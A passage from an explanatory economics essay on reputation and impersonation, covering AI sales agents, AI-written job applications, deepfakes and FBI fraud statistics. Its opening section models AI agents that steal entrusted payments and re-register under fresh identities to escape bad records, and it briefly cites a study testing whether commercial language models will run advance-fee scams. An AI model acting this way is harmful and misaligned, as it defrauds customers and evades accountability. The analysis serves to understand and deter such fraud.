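Klein and Leffler's argument assumes that buyers know which firm they are dealing with, and that a firm they have abandoned cannot return to the industry under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines what happens when sellers can return under a new name, focusing on AI agents that sell services and take payments over blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such markets, gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of customer feedback, but it does not establish who is behind the agent. An owner can therefore abandon an identifier with a bad record and create another.

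In their model an agent's reputation has two parts, the average rating and the amount of evidence behind it, and customers entrust more business to an agent with more of either. In each period the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or it can take part of what they have entrusted to it and start again with a poorer reputation. The simplest case is one in which reputations change so slowly that an honest agent can treat its own as fixed. Honesty then pays if

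f·v/(1 − β) ≥ θ·v − κ + β·N

where v is the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period, f is the share it keeps as a fee, θ is the share it can steal, and κ is the cost of starting again. A dollar received one period from now is worth β today, and N is the value of trading under the new identity.

With the values that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations, scaled up to dollars, reputation keeps an agent honest only while a new identity is worth much less than the original. The agent handles $100 of business per period and can keep a $6 fee or steal $70. Starting again costs $5, the new identity attracts only $1 of business, and a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today. The agent stays honest because honest trading is worth $120, while stealing and starting again is worth about $66. If the new identity attracted the full $100 immediately, the agent could steal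 $70 every period and spend $5 on a new identity each time, which would be worth $1,300. Cheating becomes the better choice once a new identity starts with a little over $11 of business.

A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more to agents who have one. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now, an agent with $100 of business gets $60 from honesty and about $65 from cheating. An agent with $30 of business gets $18 from honesty and less than $17 from cheating, so only the less trusted agent does better by staying honest. Whether temptation rises with reputation depends on how much an agent can steal, how large its fee is and how much it cares about the future.

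Gatta and colleagues conclude that markets should make cheats lose as much of their record as possible. A cheat who must start from nothing has less to look forward to than one who keeps a damaged name, which still has a long history behind it. Their proof holds the value of future business fixed, but simulations that let it vary generally give the same result. A market can also require deposits that agents forfeit if they cheat. However, deposits tie up money, and in the model honest agents who must post larger ones put less effort into their work.

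Unlike these agents, an impersonator exploits a reputation they never built. The agent in the model must build a record before it has anything worth stealing, and it loses that record when it cheats. The scammers in Osceola County started with Moser's record and could switch to another officer's, much like the agent whose new identity attracts all its old business at once. The $1,300 is an upper limit for such a scheme, because an impersonator reaches only some of the people who trust the victim, convinces only some of those, and may go to prison.

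Impersonation and discarded names also need different remedies. A market can discourage agents from discarding their names by making new ones expensive or by tying each to a legal person. Those measures don't stop an impersonator, who never registers a name, and they may make established names more attractive to copy. An agent could even lose its deposit if customers blame it for a fraud that an impersonator committed in its name.

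## What happened when another costly signal became nearly free?

In Spence's model, employers learn nothing from schooling once everyone can get it without effort. Job applications have recently become much closer to effortless. Before language models such as ChatGPT could do the work, a freelancer who wanted a small programming job had to read the advertisement and write a reply, and employers had reason to think well of someone whose reply dealt with the details. Freelancers apply through websites that log every click, so economists could measure how employers responded to the change.

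### What two minutes of writing was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers also see each applicant's country, ratings and past work. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert compared jobs from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

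The study measured tailoring by having a language model score proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood how complex the task was, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific scores counted double, but dropped to zero if the freelancer had sent almost the same text to another employer. In a small sample, the model disagreed with human readers no more than they disagreed with each other.

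Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the advertisement and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Some people write more slowly than others without being more careful, so the researchers also compared applications by the same person. People wrote better-tailored proposals when they took longer.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as a price cut of about $26, when the average price was $149. Employers valued tailoring, while scores for general quality made no detectable difference. Freelancers who sent better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, largely because they put in more effort. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers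 receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a rough guide was useful.

In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that wrote proposals for them. These proposals later averaged 11.9 marks out of 18, against 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, a proposal one standard deviation better helped a freelancer get hired only about as much as a $15 price cut. A standard deviation also covered more marks than before, and the effect of each extra mark on hiring had fallen by about two-thirds. A good proposal no longer predicted that the job would end with a five-star rating, although the time a freelancer had spent on the proposal still did.

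Galdin and Silbert observed these changes in the platform's records, but they could not attribute all of them to the loss of the signal. Applications per job more than doubled over the same period, and AI may also have changed the work employers posted.

### A simulated market without the signal

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the data from before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market without proposals. The simulated employers see only prices and public details such as reputation and country. They hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fall by 5 per cent, but total surplus, the combined gain of employers and workers, falls by only 1 per cent.

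Without proposals to judge by, employers rely more on price. This hurts able workers, because they tend to need higher pay and public details explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Workers who are both able and expensive lose the most, with 24 per cent fewer hires. Employers end up about as well off as before, since they get weaker workers but pay them less.

These figures depend on how the model defines ability. Nobody tested the freelancers' skills, so the model infers ability from how long they spent on their applications and what they charged, assuming that more able people find the effort easier. The simulation also removes the whole value of proposals, but employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, so it shows how far the damage could go, and the real loss up to 2024 was probably smaller.

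### What employers turned to

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined what employers on the same platform used instead. They followed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the advertisement. Employers could not see who had used the new button. The button made letters much more tailored, and it helped people who had written generic letters the most.

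The link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52 per cent, starting in the first month. Over the same period, the link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, strengthened by 22 per cent. When deciding whom to talk to, employers were relying less on what applicants wrote about themselves and more on reviews from earlier employers, but they gave reputation no more weight than before in the final choice.

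Letters written without the button also lost value. Their link with callbacks weakened by 36 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for letters written with it. Some people who did not use the button were probably using ChatGPT, but employers could not tell which ones, so they discounted the other letters too. Employers who had hired on the platform before the button arrived discounted tailoring by about half, and the others by a little over a quarter.

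Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages, which seems to conflict with the simulated 5 per cent fall in pay. But they followed the market for only five months after the button arrived, when letters still had some value. They also had no measure of hired workers' ability, which is what changes most in the simulation.

Experiments also found that evaluators looked for other evidence. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) compared evaluators' judgments of pitches, written by job candidates and entrepreneurs with and without ChatGPT, with the writers' real expertise. ChatGPT made the evaluators' errors 4 to 9 per cent larger, and they asked for more of the costlier checks, such as background investigations. For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, it made judgments more accurate, because it helped experts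 more than non-experts. In the field experiments of *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models put more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) show mathematically that the more applicants differ in how easily they can make an application look better, the closer the best hiring rule comes to using credentials and work history alone. That rule doesn't help people without a work history, and Cui and colleagues warn that school leavers and college applicants may have little to show besides the application itself. Qian and Yu suggest hiring the applicants with the strongest records directly and letting some of the others qualify through an optional report that is demanding enough to deter weak candidates.

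### Why easier imitation can cost able people more

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, distinguishes "artifacts" such as cover letters, which AI can help produce, from "hard signals" such as supervised work trials, where AI helps much less. In his model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than it saves able ones, so able applicants may have to spend more than before to stand out.

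Suppose being taken for an able worker is worth $100. Writing by hand, a weak applicant spends $10 of effort on each unit of a letter's quality, and an able one spends $5. Able applicants have to write letters of 10 units, which cost them $50, because a weak applicant would have to spend the full $100 to match that quality. AI then cuts the cost of a unit, including fees, to $2 for weak applicants and $1.60 for able ones. A weak applicant can now match the old letter for $20, so able applicants need 50 units, which cost them $80.

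A supervised trial is a cheaper way to stand out. In the table, a trial costs an able applicant 30 cents of effort for every dollar it costs a weak one.

| How able applicants prove themselves | Letter quality needed | Cost to an able applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Letter by hand | 10 units | $50 |
| Letter with AI | 50 units | $80 |
| Letter with AI, and a trial that costs the weak $50 | 25 units | $55 |
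| Trial that costs the weak $100 | None | $30 |

A letter costs able applicants more with AI because AI raised their cost per unit, relative to that of weak applicants, from half to four-fifths.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar result for workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The most able workers buy none and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before it existed. Some Indian engineering students describe something similar in *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), where one found job interviews "a lot harder than what the actual job might be". The study, which is based on students' own accounts, suggests that harder tests of the same kind demand more effort from applicants without giving employers a better idea of how they would do the job.

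Able applicants may also give up trying to stand out. Suppose the same AI requires a $24 subscription. Weak applicants find it worth buying for any letter of 3 units or more, while able applicants do better writing by hand up to about 7 units. Just above 3 units, each extra unit costs the weak $2 and the able $5, so a slightly better letter is no evidence of ability. To prove themselves, the able would have to write 38 units at a cost of about $85, which leaves them $15 of the $100. If half the applicants are able and everyone stops at 3 units, the employer treats them all as average, which is worth $50 to each. The able then keep $35 after $15 of effort, more than the $15 they would keep by proving themselves, so they stop at 3 units and the employer can't tell who is able.

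More testing doesn't always solve this, because the company selling the AI can respond. In one of Vaccari's cases, a rule makes employers offer longer trials, so able applicants need less help with their letters. The company then earns more by selling to weak applicants instead. Everyone ends up submitting the same application, and the employer knows less than before the rule. Trials are certain to reveal ability only if they are demanding enough to deter weak applicants on their own.

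### How far the comparison with voices goes

A freelancer who uses AI to write a better application letter than he could is exaggerating his own ability under his own name. If he gets the job and does it badly, the bad review goes on his record. A cloned voice, unlike an application, is evidence about someone other than the person using it. In Osceola County, scammers cloned Steve Moser's voice, so any harm falls on his record and not on theirs.

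The employers' remedy of checking work histories therefore isn't enough for voices. They could rely on those histories because Freelancer.com attaches reviews to an account that, with rare exceptions, only the reviewed freelancer can use. A resident who looks up Moser's career after a suspicious voicemail will find that he is a real officer with a good name, which makes the scam more convincing. She needs evidence that the message came from him, which she could get by calling his office on its published number. Cetemen and Ozdenoren contrast their workers, who imitate evidence of a hidden ability, with people who buy counterfeit luxury goods for an exclusive label, and a cloned voice is closer to the counterfeit label.

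The owner of a voice also can't outdo an impersonator the way Vaccari's able applicants outdo weak ones. Applicants can always make a letter longer or more detailed, but Moser can't sound more like himself than he already does. A hard signal can still set him apart, because he can easily meet a resident at the sheriff's office and an impersonator can't.

In both cases, though, people lose trust in genuine examples as well as fakes, and start looking for evidence that is harder to copy. Employers gave less weight even to letters written without the button, and the players in Müller and Choong's listening game seem to have grown warier of real voices.

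The public may adjust to cloned voices more slowly than employers adjusted to AI-written letters. An employer on Freelancer.com compares dozens of applications, and a bad choice wastes at most a few hundred dollars. Gary Schildhorn had only one call to judge from, and he believed his son was in trouble.

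## Does a cloned voice lower the cost of being believed?

Three years after his paper on reputation premiums, Carl Shapiro returned to the subject with Gene Grossman, this time with counterfeiters in the market. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Counterfeit-Product Trade*, considered fakes that buyers cannot tell from the genuine article. (The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 1988.)

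Their example is branded jeans. Home firms sell good jeans at a price that includes the reputation premium. Foreign firms make cheap jeans, which they can sell honestly or under a home firm's label, and customs officers seize some of the falsely labelled ones. Buyers learn how good a pair is only by wearing it, but they expect a certain share of fakes. To take invented figures, if a genuine pair is worth $100 to a buyer, a fake is worth $20 and one labelled pair in ten is fake, then a labelled pair is worth $92.

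A buyer who gets a bad pair asks friends about theirs. Buyers conclude that the firm itself has cut corners, and stop buying from it, only if bad pairs are more common than they would expect from fakes alone. An honest firm therefore keeps its good name. It also has as much reason to stay honest as before, because counterfeiters take the same share of its sales whether or not it cheats. But it still loses that share, and the remaining buyers value the label less.

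Counterfeiters keep entering the market until their revenue from the jeans, after customs seizures, only just covers their costs. If genuine firms can also enter freely, counterfeiting always leaves the home country worse off. Some buyers pay full price for generic jeans, and firms choose their quality and prices partly to keep counterfeiters out. If the number of genuine firms is fixed, they can gain, since the threat of counterfeiting may stop them undercutting one another, though a sheriff's office probably could not profit that way. The market for good products sometimes collapses. Grossman and Shapiro give the example of Louis Vuitton, which left the Italian handbag market after intense competition with counterfeiters.

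### How much a recording tells a listener

Fakes also make genuine recordings weaker evidence. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, measured this loss with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information. A recording carries information that an event happened if the recording is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. The larger the ratio between those two likelihoods, the more information the recording carries. Fakes lower the ratio by making a recording more likely to exist when the event didn't happen. In the earlier example of a phone call, the ratio fell from 100 to 1.25 as more impostors became able to imitate the voice.

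*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), a reply to Fallis, illustrates his argument with a video of a politician committing a crime. The chance that the video is true might have been 90 per cent before deepfakes and 50 per cent afterwards. The odds have dropped from 9:1 to 1:1, so the video is a ninth as informative as it was.

Fallis compares fakes to harmless king snakes that have bands like those of venomous coral snakes. The more imitators there are, the less a predator learns from the bands. Field research supports the comparison. Predators attack harmless ringed snakes more often further north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes are rarer, according to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001).

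*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* accepts that fakes reduce information but argues that they don't seriously threaten recordings. Part of its argument no longer holds for voices. That part assumed that convincing fakes took far more resources to make than honest recordings, because a forger needed a graphics processor, editing skill and plenty of footage.

Whether trust survives fakes also depends on how much harm a mistake does. An insect that finds no pollen in a fake flower has lost little, so it can go on visiting flowers even when most are fake. If the fakes are carnivorous, even a few make visiting flowers too risky. People could likewise go on trusting videos if most of the fakes were harmless clips of cats in funny situations. Fakers also depend on genuine recordings, since nobody would believe a fake if people had stopped trusting recordings altogether.

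*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) asks whether the damage comes from the fakes that exist or from the ability to make them. If a currency were very easy to forge, a note's appearance would be poor evidence that it was genuine, even if nobody had forged one yet. Harris concludes that what matters is how likely fakes are to turn up. That likelihood depends on how much impersonators expect to earn, and so on how many people believe them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how far to trust a recording at a given share of fakes, but acknowledges that in practice senders choose that share.

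### A game between impersonators and listeners

An invented game can show where the share of fakes settles. Its figures are round numbers and come from no data.

A listener receives a message in a trusted voice and cannot tell whether it is genuine. Acting on a genuine message gains the listener $100, perhaps by avoiding a late fee. Acting on a fake loses the listener $900, which goes to the impersonator. Ignoring a message gains and loses nothing. Each attempt costs the impersonator a fixed amount, which covers phone numbers, time, research and the clone. Anyone may become an impersonator, and the number of genuine messages stays the same.

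If a share s of messages is fake, acting on a message is worth, on average,

100(1 − s) − 900s

dollars. That is zero when s is 10 per cent. Below 10 per cent every listener should act, and above it nobody should. An impersonator earns $900 from each listener who acts, so impersonators break even when the share of listeners who act equals the cost of an attempt divided by $900.

If each attempt costs $1,000, impersonation loses money even when everybody falls for it, so nobody sends fakes and listeners can safely act on every message. This was roughly the situation with voices before cloning.

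Now suppose that cloning and cheap calls bring the cost down to $90. Listeners still trust every message, so a believed fake costs $90 and brings in $900. The profit attracts more impersonators until more than 10 per cent of messages are fake, and listeners then do better to ignore them all. But if everybody ignored every message, impersonators would give up and messages would be safe again. The game settles between these extremes, with 10 per cent of messages fake and one listener in ten acting on them. Impersonators then need ten attempts for each success, so a believed fake costs them $900. (The two figures of 10 per cent match by coincidence. The share of fakes depends on the listener's stakes of $100 and $900, and the share of listeners who act depends on the $90.)

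If the voice accounted for $9 of the $90 that an attempt costs, free cloning would lower that cost to $81. The share of listeners who act would fall from 10 to 9 per cent, so impersonators would need about 11 attempts for each success, and a believed message would still cost $900. The price of cloning doesn't change that figure in this game, because newcomers keep arriving until a believed message costs as much as it brings in.

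When the cost of an attempt falls from $1,000 to $90, impersonation becomes profitable for the first time and the number of deceivers grows, as Ferrara expects. When the cost falls again to $81, the share of fakes eventually returns to 10 per cent and fewer people believe them. The game also gives a reason for the worry about easily forged currency. Once an attempt costs less than $900, a world without fakes can't last, because listeners would believe everything and the first impersonator would make money.

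### What genuine speakers lose

Most of the harm in the game comes from the loss of trust in genuine speakers. Without fakes, 1,000 genuine messages are worth $100,000 to the people who receive them. When an attempt costs $90, listeners act on only 100 of those messages and gain $10,000. They also act on about 11 of the 111 fakes and lose $10,000. The impersonators spend about as much on their 111 attempts as they steal, so they gain nothing. Recorded fraud losses would be $10,000, but listeners are $100,000 worse off than without fakes, and nine in ten genuine messages are ignored.

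Free cloning reduces the amount stolen to about $9,000, because fewer listeners act. It also makes genuine speakers slightly worse off, since listeners ignore 91 per cent of their messages. A fall in recorded losses may therefore mean people have stopped answering. If discouraged speakers send half as many messages, impersonators have to halve theirs too, because listeners won't tolerate a larger share of fakes.

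Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, reached a similar result for phishing, in which fraudsters imitate a bank or other trusted body to steal passwords. They compared it to fishing in waters open to everyone. Each phisher takes money from the common pool and makes victims more careful. New phishers keep arriving until the average one earns no more than they could in another job. A cheaper method is profitable only for those who adopt it first, because others soon copy it and the extra effort reduces the total takings. They considered the loss of trust in email and online commerce more serious than the stolen money.

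Listening tests suggest that some of this doubt already falls on real voices. Bhatti and colleagues had two American men read scam scripts aloud, and most of the 22 listeners took five of the eight recordings for machine voices. Players in Müller and Choong's game had become worse at recognising genuine speech, and the paper recommends that campaigns about fakes also warn people against doubting too much. But about half the clips in the game were fake, a far higher share than people hear on the phone, so players had good reason to be suspicious.

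### What a check changes

Suppose listeners can find out for certain whether a message is genuine, perhaps by calling the sheriff's office, at a cost of $9 in time and trouble.

Checking a message saves the listener $900 if it is fake and nothing if it is genuine, so a check is worth paying $9 for when more than 1 per cent of messages are fake. An impersonator now succeeds only with listeners who don't check, and breaks even when 10 per cent of messages go unchecked. In equilibrium, 1 per cent of messages are therefore fake and listeners check 90 per cent of messages. They act on every genuine message, checked or not.

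When listeners can check messages, impersonators send about ten fakes for every 1,000 genuine ones. One succeeds and brings in $900. Listeners spend about $8,200 on checks and keep nearly $91,000 of the original $100,000. Without the check, they kept nothing. The check also stops cheaper cloning from reducing belief in genuine speakers. If an attempt costs $81 instead of $90, listeners check 91 per cent of messages instead of 90, and fakes stay at 1 per cent.

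Cash, like the voice, has become cheaper to copy. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, modelled counterfeiters who can enter the market freely and people who choose how carefully to examine each note. They compared the model with records of counterfeit American money, mostly from the Secret Service. Excluding Colombian counterfeits, counterfeiters used scanners, colour printers and other digital methods for 14 per cent of the fake $20 notes that reached the public in 1995 and 98 per cent in 2004. Cheap copying did some harm, since the rate at which fakes reached the public has risen by 75 per cent since 1970, but only about one American note in 10,000 is counterfeit.

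Quercioli and Smith stress the importance of how easily people can check a note. Canada introduced coloured notes in the 1970s, and because people notice colour at a glance, the rate of fakes reaching the public fell by 93 to 99 per cent for each denomination, at least for a time. In their model, people also examine large notes more carefully than small ones. Listeners in the game likewise check larger requests more often, and when an impersonator asks for $9,000 instead of $900, they check 99 per cent of messages.

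Protecting the currency costs far more than counterfeiters take from the public. Americans lost $80 million to counterfeit notes in 2011. Quercioli and Smith suggest that counterfeiting accounts for perhaps $1.5 billion of public spending on printing and policing, not counting the time people spend examining their money. In the game, listeners spend nine times as much on checks as impersonators steal.

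A useful check on a voice has to test something other than its sound, and the speaker often has to make that check possible, for instance by publishing a telephone number and answering it. A speaker who doesn't can be believed less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a case in which three recordings in ten are fake and 90 per cent of the genuine ones carry a provenance record, signed data about who issued them. Even after a strong detector has passed it, a recording without such a record is only 69 per cent likely to be genuine, because most honest speakers would have signed.

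### When earning belief becomes cheaper

Earned credibility also has a cost per believed message. Suppose a speaker has spent $100,000 building a reputation that doesn't wear out. At 5 per cent interest, that investment costs the speaker $5,000 a year. If sending a message costs nothing more, the cost per believed message is $5,000 divided by the number of messages people act on that year.

Once listeners have adjusted to fakes that cost $90 an attempt, they act on one genuine message in ten. A speaker who sends 20 messages a year gets two believed, at $2,500 each, while an impersonator pays $900 per believed message. A speaker who sends 100 gets ten believed, at $500 each. Earning belief becomes cheaper than borrowing it at about 56 messages a year. With a $9 check, listeners act on every genuine message, and that threshold falls to about six.

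| Situation | Genuine messages people act on | Impersonator's cost per believed message | Messages a year at which earning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 an attempt, listeners still trust everyone | 100% | $90 | 56 |
| $90 an attempt, listeners have adjusted | 10% | $900 | 56 |
| Free cloning, $81 an attempt, listeners have adjusted | 9% | $900 | 62 |
| AI also makes the calls, $9 an attempt, listeners have adjusted | 1% | $900 | 556 |
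| Any of these costs, listeners have adjusted and can check for $9 | 100% | $900 | 6 |

When listeners become wary, each believed message costs ten times as much for both the impersonator and the genuine speaker. This doesn't help the speaker compete, because they still need 56 messages, as they did before. The speaker gains an advantage only if listeners can tell genuine messages from fake ones. Without a way to check, the speaker's position gets worse every time impersonation becomes cheaper.

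A message here means one message to one listener, so a newsreader with 10,000 listeners passes every threshold in the table with a single broadcast. People who reach few listeners fare much worse. A retired deputy who telephones three former neighbours a year would pay more per believed message than an impersonator does, even with the check. In practice, the deputy built that reputation for other reasons and would hardly count the interest as a cost.

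### Slow learners, rival impersonators and credulous listeners

The game assumes that listeners are all alike and know how common fakes are, and that a check is never wrong. It also assumes that impersonators compete freely and don't care about the trust they destroy.

Real listeners take time to learn from news reports, friends and their own losses, and impersonators profit in the meantime. If the share of listeners who act fell steadily from 100 to 10 per cent over three years, and impersonators called at a constant rate, a believed message would cost them about $164 over that period instead of $900. Herley and Florêncio mention English privateers who earned unusually high profits by robbing Spanish and French ships in the late 1620s. Competition removed those profits within four years. In Grossman and Shapiro's market, too, counterfeits take a larger share when buyers are slower to learn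 about quality.

Listeners can also become too wary. If an attempt costs $90 and fewer than one in ten listeners acts on the message, impersonators lose money and stop. Listeners who keep ignoring messages after that miss genuine ones to avoid fakes that hardly anyone is sending.

Competition among impersonators eliminates their profit. A single gang that controlled all the fakes could send 110 for every 1,000 genuine messages, keeping fakes just under the 10 per cent of messages that listeners tolerate. Listeners would act on every message, and the gang would clear about $89,000. When anyone can enter, no impersonator has a reason to hold back, because each keeps the money from an extra call while almost all the distrust it causes affects others. Belief falls to 10 per cent and the profit disappears. Genuine speakers would be better off under the gang, because people would still act on their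 messages.

Some impersonators may work at a loss. Herley and Florêncio suggest that stories of easy money keep attracting newcomers to phishing, and that experienced phishers may earn more by selling them tools and services than by phishing themselves. *Counterfeiting in primary markets* (Atsumi, 2016) likewise finds that counterfeiting can persist even when counterfeiters lose along with honest sellers. Where impersonators overestimate their chances, a believed message costs them more than it brings in, and genuine speakers face more doubt than the game predicts.

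Credulous listeners are the biggest problem for the claim that cheap cloning doesn't lower the cost of being believed. Suppose 5 per cent of listeners act on every message, whatever the risk. At $90 an attempt, impersonators need 10 per cent to act, so they still depend on some of the other listeners. But if AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $9, they need only 1 per cent. The credulous listeners alone then bring in $45 for every $9 spent, and a believed message costs $180 instead of $900. Impersonation stays profitable even if everybody else ignores every message. New impersonators keep arriving until the credulous have lost so much that a believed message brings in only $180.

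A check still protects the other listeners, and it is worth $9 to them until fakes outnumber genuine messages by about ten to one. But the speaker with the $100,000 reputation now needs 28 messages a year, instead of six, before being believed costs them less than it costs an impersonator. The impersonator's cost falls enough to cause this increase only if software also does the research and the talking, because cheap cloning alone saves only $9 of the $90 in the game.

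*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether commercial language models will run an advance-fee scam, describes when such a scam can be profitable. The conversations must cost very little, be mostly with people who will pay, or bring in enough from those who do to cover the rest. An impersonator with a list of credulous people meets the second condition. At $9 an attempt, deceiving each of them costs $9, however wary everyone else has become.

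## Do scam records show that cloned voices pay?

Complaints from victims offer a rough check on these calculations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began counting complaints that mention artificial intelligence with its 2025 figures. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 per cent of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

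### What the FBI counts

A complaint is AI-related if it contains "a reference to artificial intelligence", whatever the AI did. Besides cloned voices, the FBI describes criminals using chatbots to write emails in the style of a company's chief executive, invent profiles and scripts for online romances, and hold thousands of slightly different conversations with possible investors. The definition also seems broad enough to include complaints from people who lost money on a trading platform that merely claimed to use AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it has brought cases against companies that exaggerated how much their AI could earn for customers.

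The table lists the five types of crime most relevant to impersonation. Each average is the FBI's total losses for that type divided by the number of complaints, including complaints from people who lost nothing.

| Crime type | All losses | AI-related losses | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) | $39,900 | $20,300 |
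| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million (1.0%) | $224,100 | $122,500 |
| Technical and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million (0.9%) | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) | $30,400 | $40,400 |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million (0.9%) | $27,200 | $24,600 |

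The average AI-related loss is nearly twice the average for other complaints, but about two-thirds of that gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud costs its victims far more than most crimes, and it accounts for 19 per cent of AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of the rest. If the other complaints had included the same share of investment fraud, their average loss would have been about $33,300 instead of $20,300.

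Most of the remaining third comes from investment fraud itself, where AI-related losses were 24 per cent higher on average. AI may have persuaded victims to hand over more money. But long-running frauds may also both cost more and give victims more time to notice a chatbot, in which case AI might not have increased the losses.

In two types of fraud, people who mentioned AI lost less on average than people who did not. These are technical support fraud, in which a caller pretends to be from a company such as Microsoft, and confidence and romance fraud, which includes calls from supposed relatives in trouble. In government impersonation, the averages are close. If cloned voices regularly drew much larger sums from victims, these categories would probably show some sign of it, although each contains only a few hundred AI-related complaints.

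The breakdown by type is also incomplete. It covers 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and $799 million of the $893 million, and the FBI does not explain where the rest belong.

### How much of it could be cloned voices

Three of the FBI's figures come closest to measuring losses to scams that copy a particular person's voice. The largest is $30 million for business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business account to redirect a payment. That figure includes requests for money in a cloned voice, but also chatbot-written emails. The $7 million for government impersonation would include calls like those in Osceola County.

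The last is a little over $5 million for "distress" calls, in which a loved one seems to be in trouble. The FBI mentions cloning when it describes these calls, but doesn't say clearly whether the $5 million covers all of them or only those whose complaints mentioned AI. The figure may also leave some calls out, because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type. A fake kidnapping like the one in Boone County might count as extortion, where AI-related losses were $2.9 million.

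The three figures total about $42 million, which is 5 per cent of AI-related losses and 0.2 per cent of all losses reported to IC3.

Business losses are a poor guide to year-to-year trends because a handful of cases determine the total. Only 135 of the complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) describes a fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024, when a finance employee joined a video conference with what seemed to be several colleagues. The other participants were deepfakes made in advance, and the employee authorized transfers of about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). That one fraud took nearly as much as American businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in all of 2025. A transfer of $108 million, like the one Cole mentions, would have more than quadrupled the American figure.

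Some harm is not recorded as a financial loss. The FBI describes job applicants who use faked voices in online interviews, sometimes with lip movements that don't match the words. They seem to want access to the company's network more than its money. AI-related employment fraud cost victims almost $13 million, but that figure is probably a poor measure of what such access is worth.

### What a rise caused by cloning would look like

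The FBI's figures can't show whether AI-related losses are rising, because 2025 was the first year with an AI label. The older categories go back further, so they can be used to compare 2023 with 2025. The effects of cheap voice cloning should show up in that comparison, since it was already on sale in January 2024, when Carpenter used it to imitate President Biden.

A cloned voice helps a scammer by sounding like someone the listener knows. If cloning were driving fraud, losses should have grown fastest in scams where criminals imitate bosses and relatives. Cloning should have made much less difference to technical support fraud, because the victim has never heard the supposed technician.

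| FBI losses by crime type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and customer support | $0.92 billion | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
| All types | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +67% |
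| Confidence and romance | $0.65 billion | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |

Losses have grown in almost the opposite pattern to the one we would expect if cloned voices paid. Losses from technical support fraud more than doubled, while those from business email compromise, where a cloned boss's voice would be most useful, barely changed in two years. Confidence and romance fraud grew more slowly than fraud as a whole.

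Losses to government impersonation, the only category that seems at first to fit the cloning explanation, almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, rising by $392 million. AI-related complaints account for $7 million. Cloning could explain the whole increase only if victims mentioned AI for about one in every 56 dollars they lost to cloned voices. Nearly all the growth came from a larger number of complaints, as the average loss rose only from about $23,400 to $24,600.

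The FTC's figures for government impersonation rose much less, by 17 per cent, from $789 million to $920 million (FTC, 2026). This wide disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any single agency's change over one year. The FTC's database also includes complaints made to IC3, so the two agencies' totals can't be added together.

The FTC reports that losses to impostor scams of every kind reached $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly 20 per cent more than in 2024. Losses to all fraud grew faster, by about 25 per cent to $15.9 billion, so the rise in impostor losses may not be an effect of cheap impersonation. The share lost to impostors slipped from about 23 to 22 per cent. Since 2020, losses to impostors have nearly tripled, while losses to all fraud have more than quadrupled.

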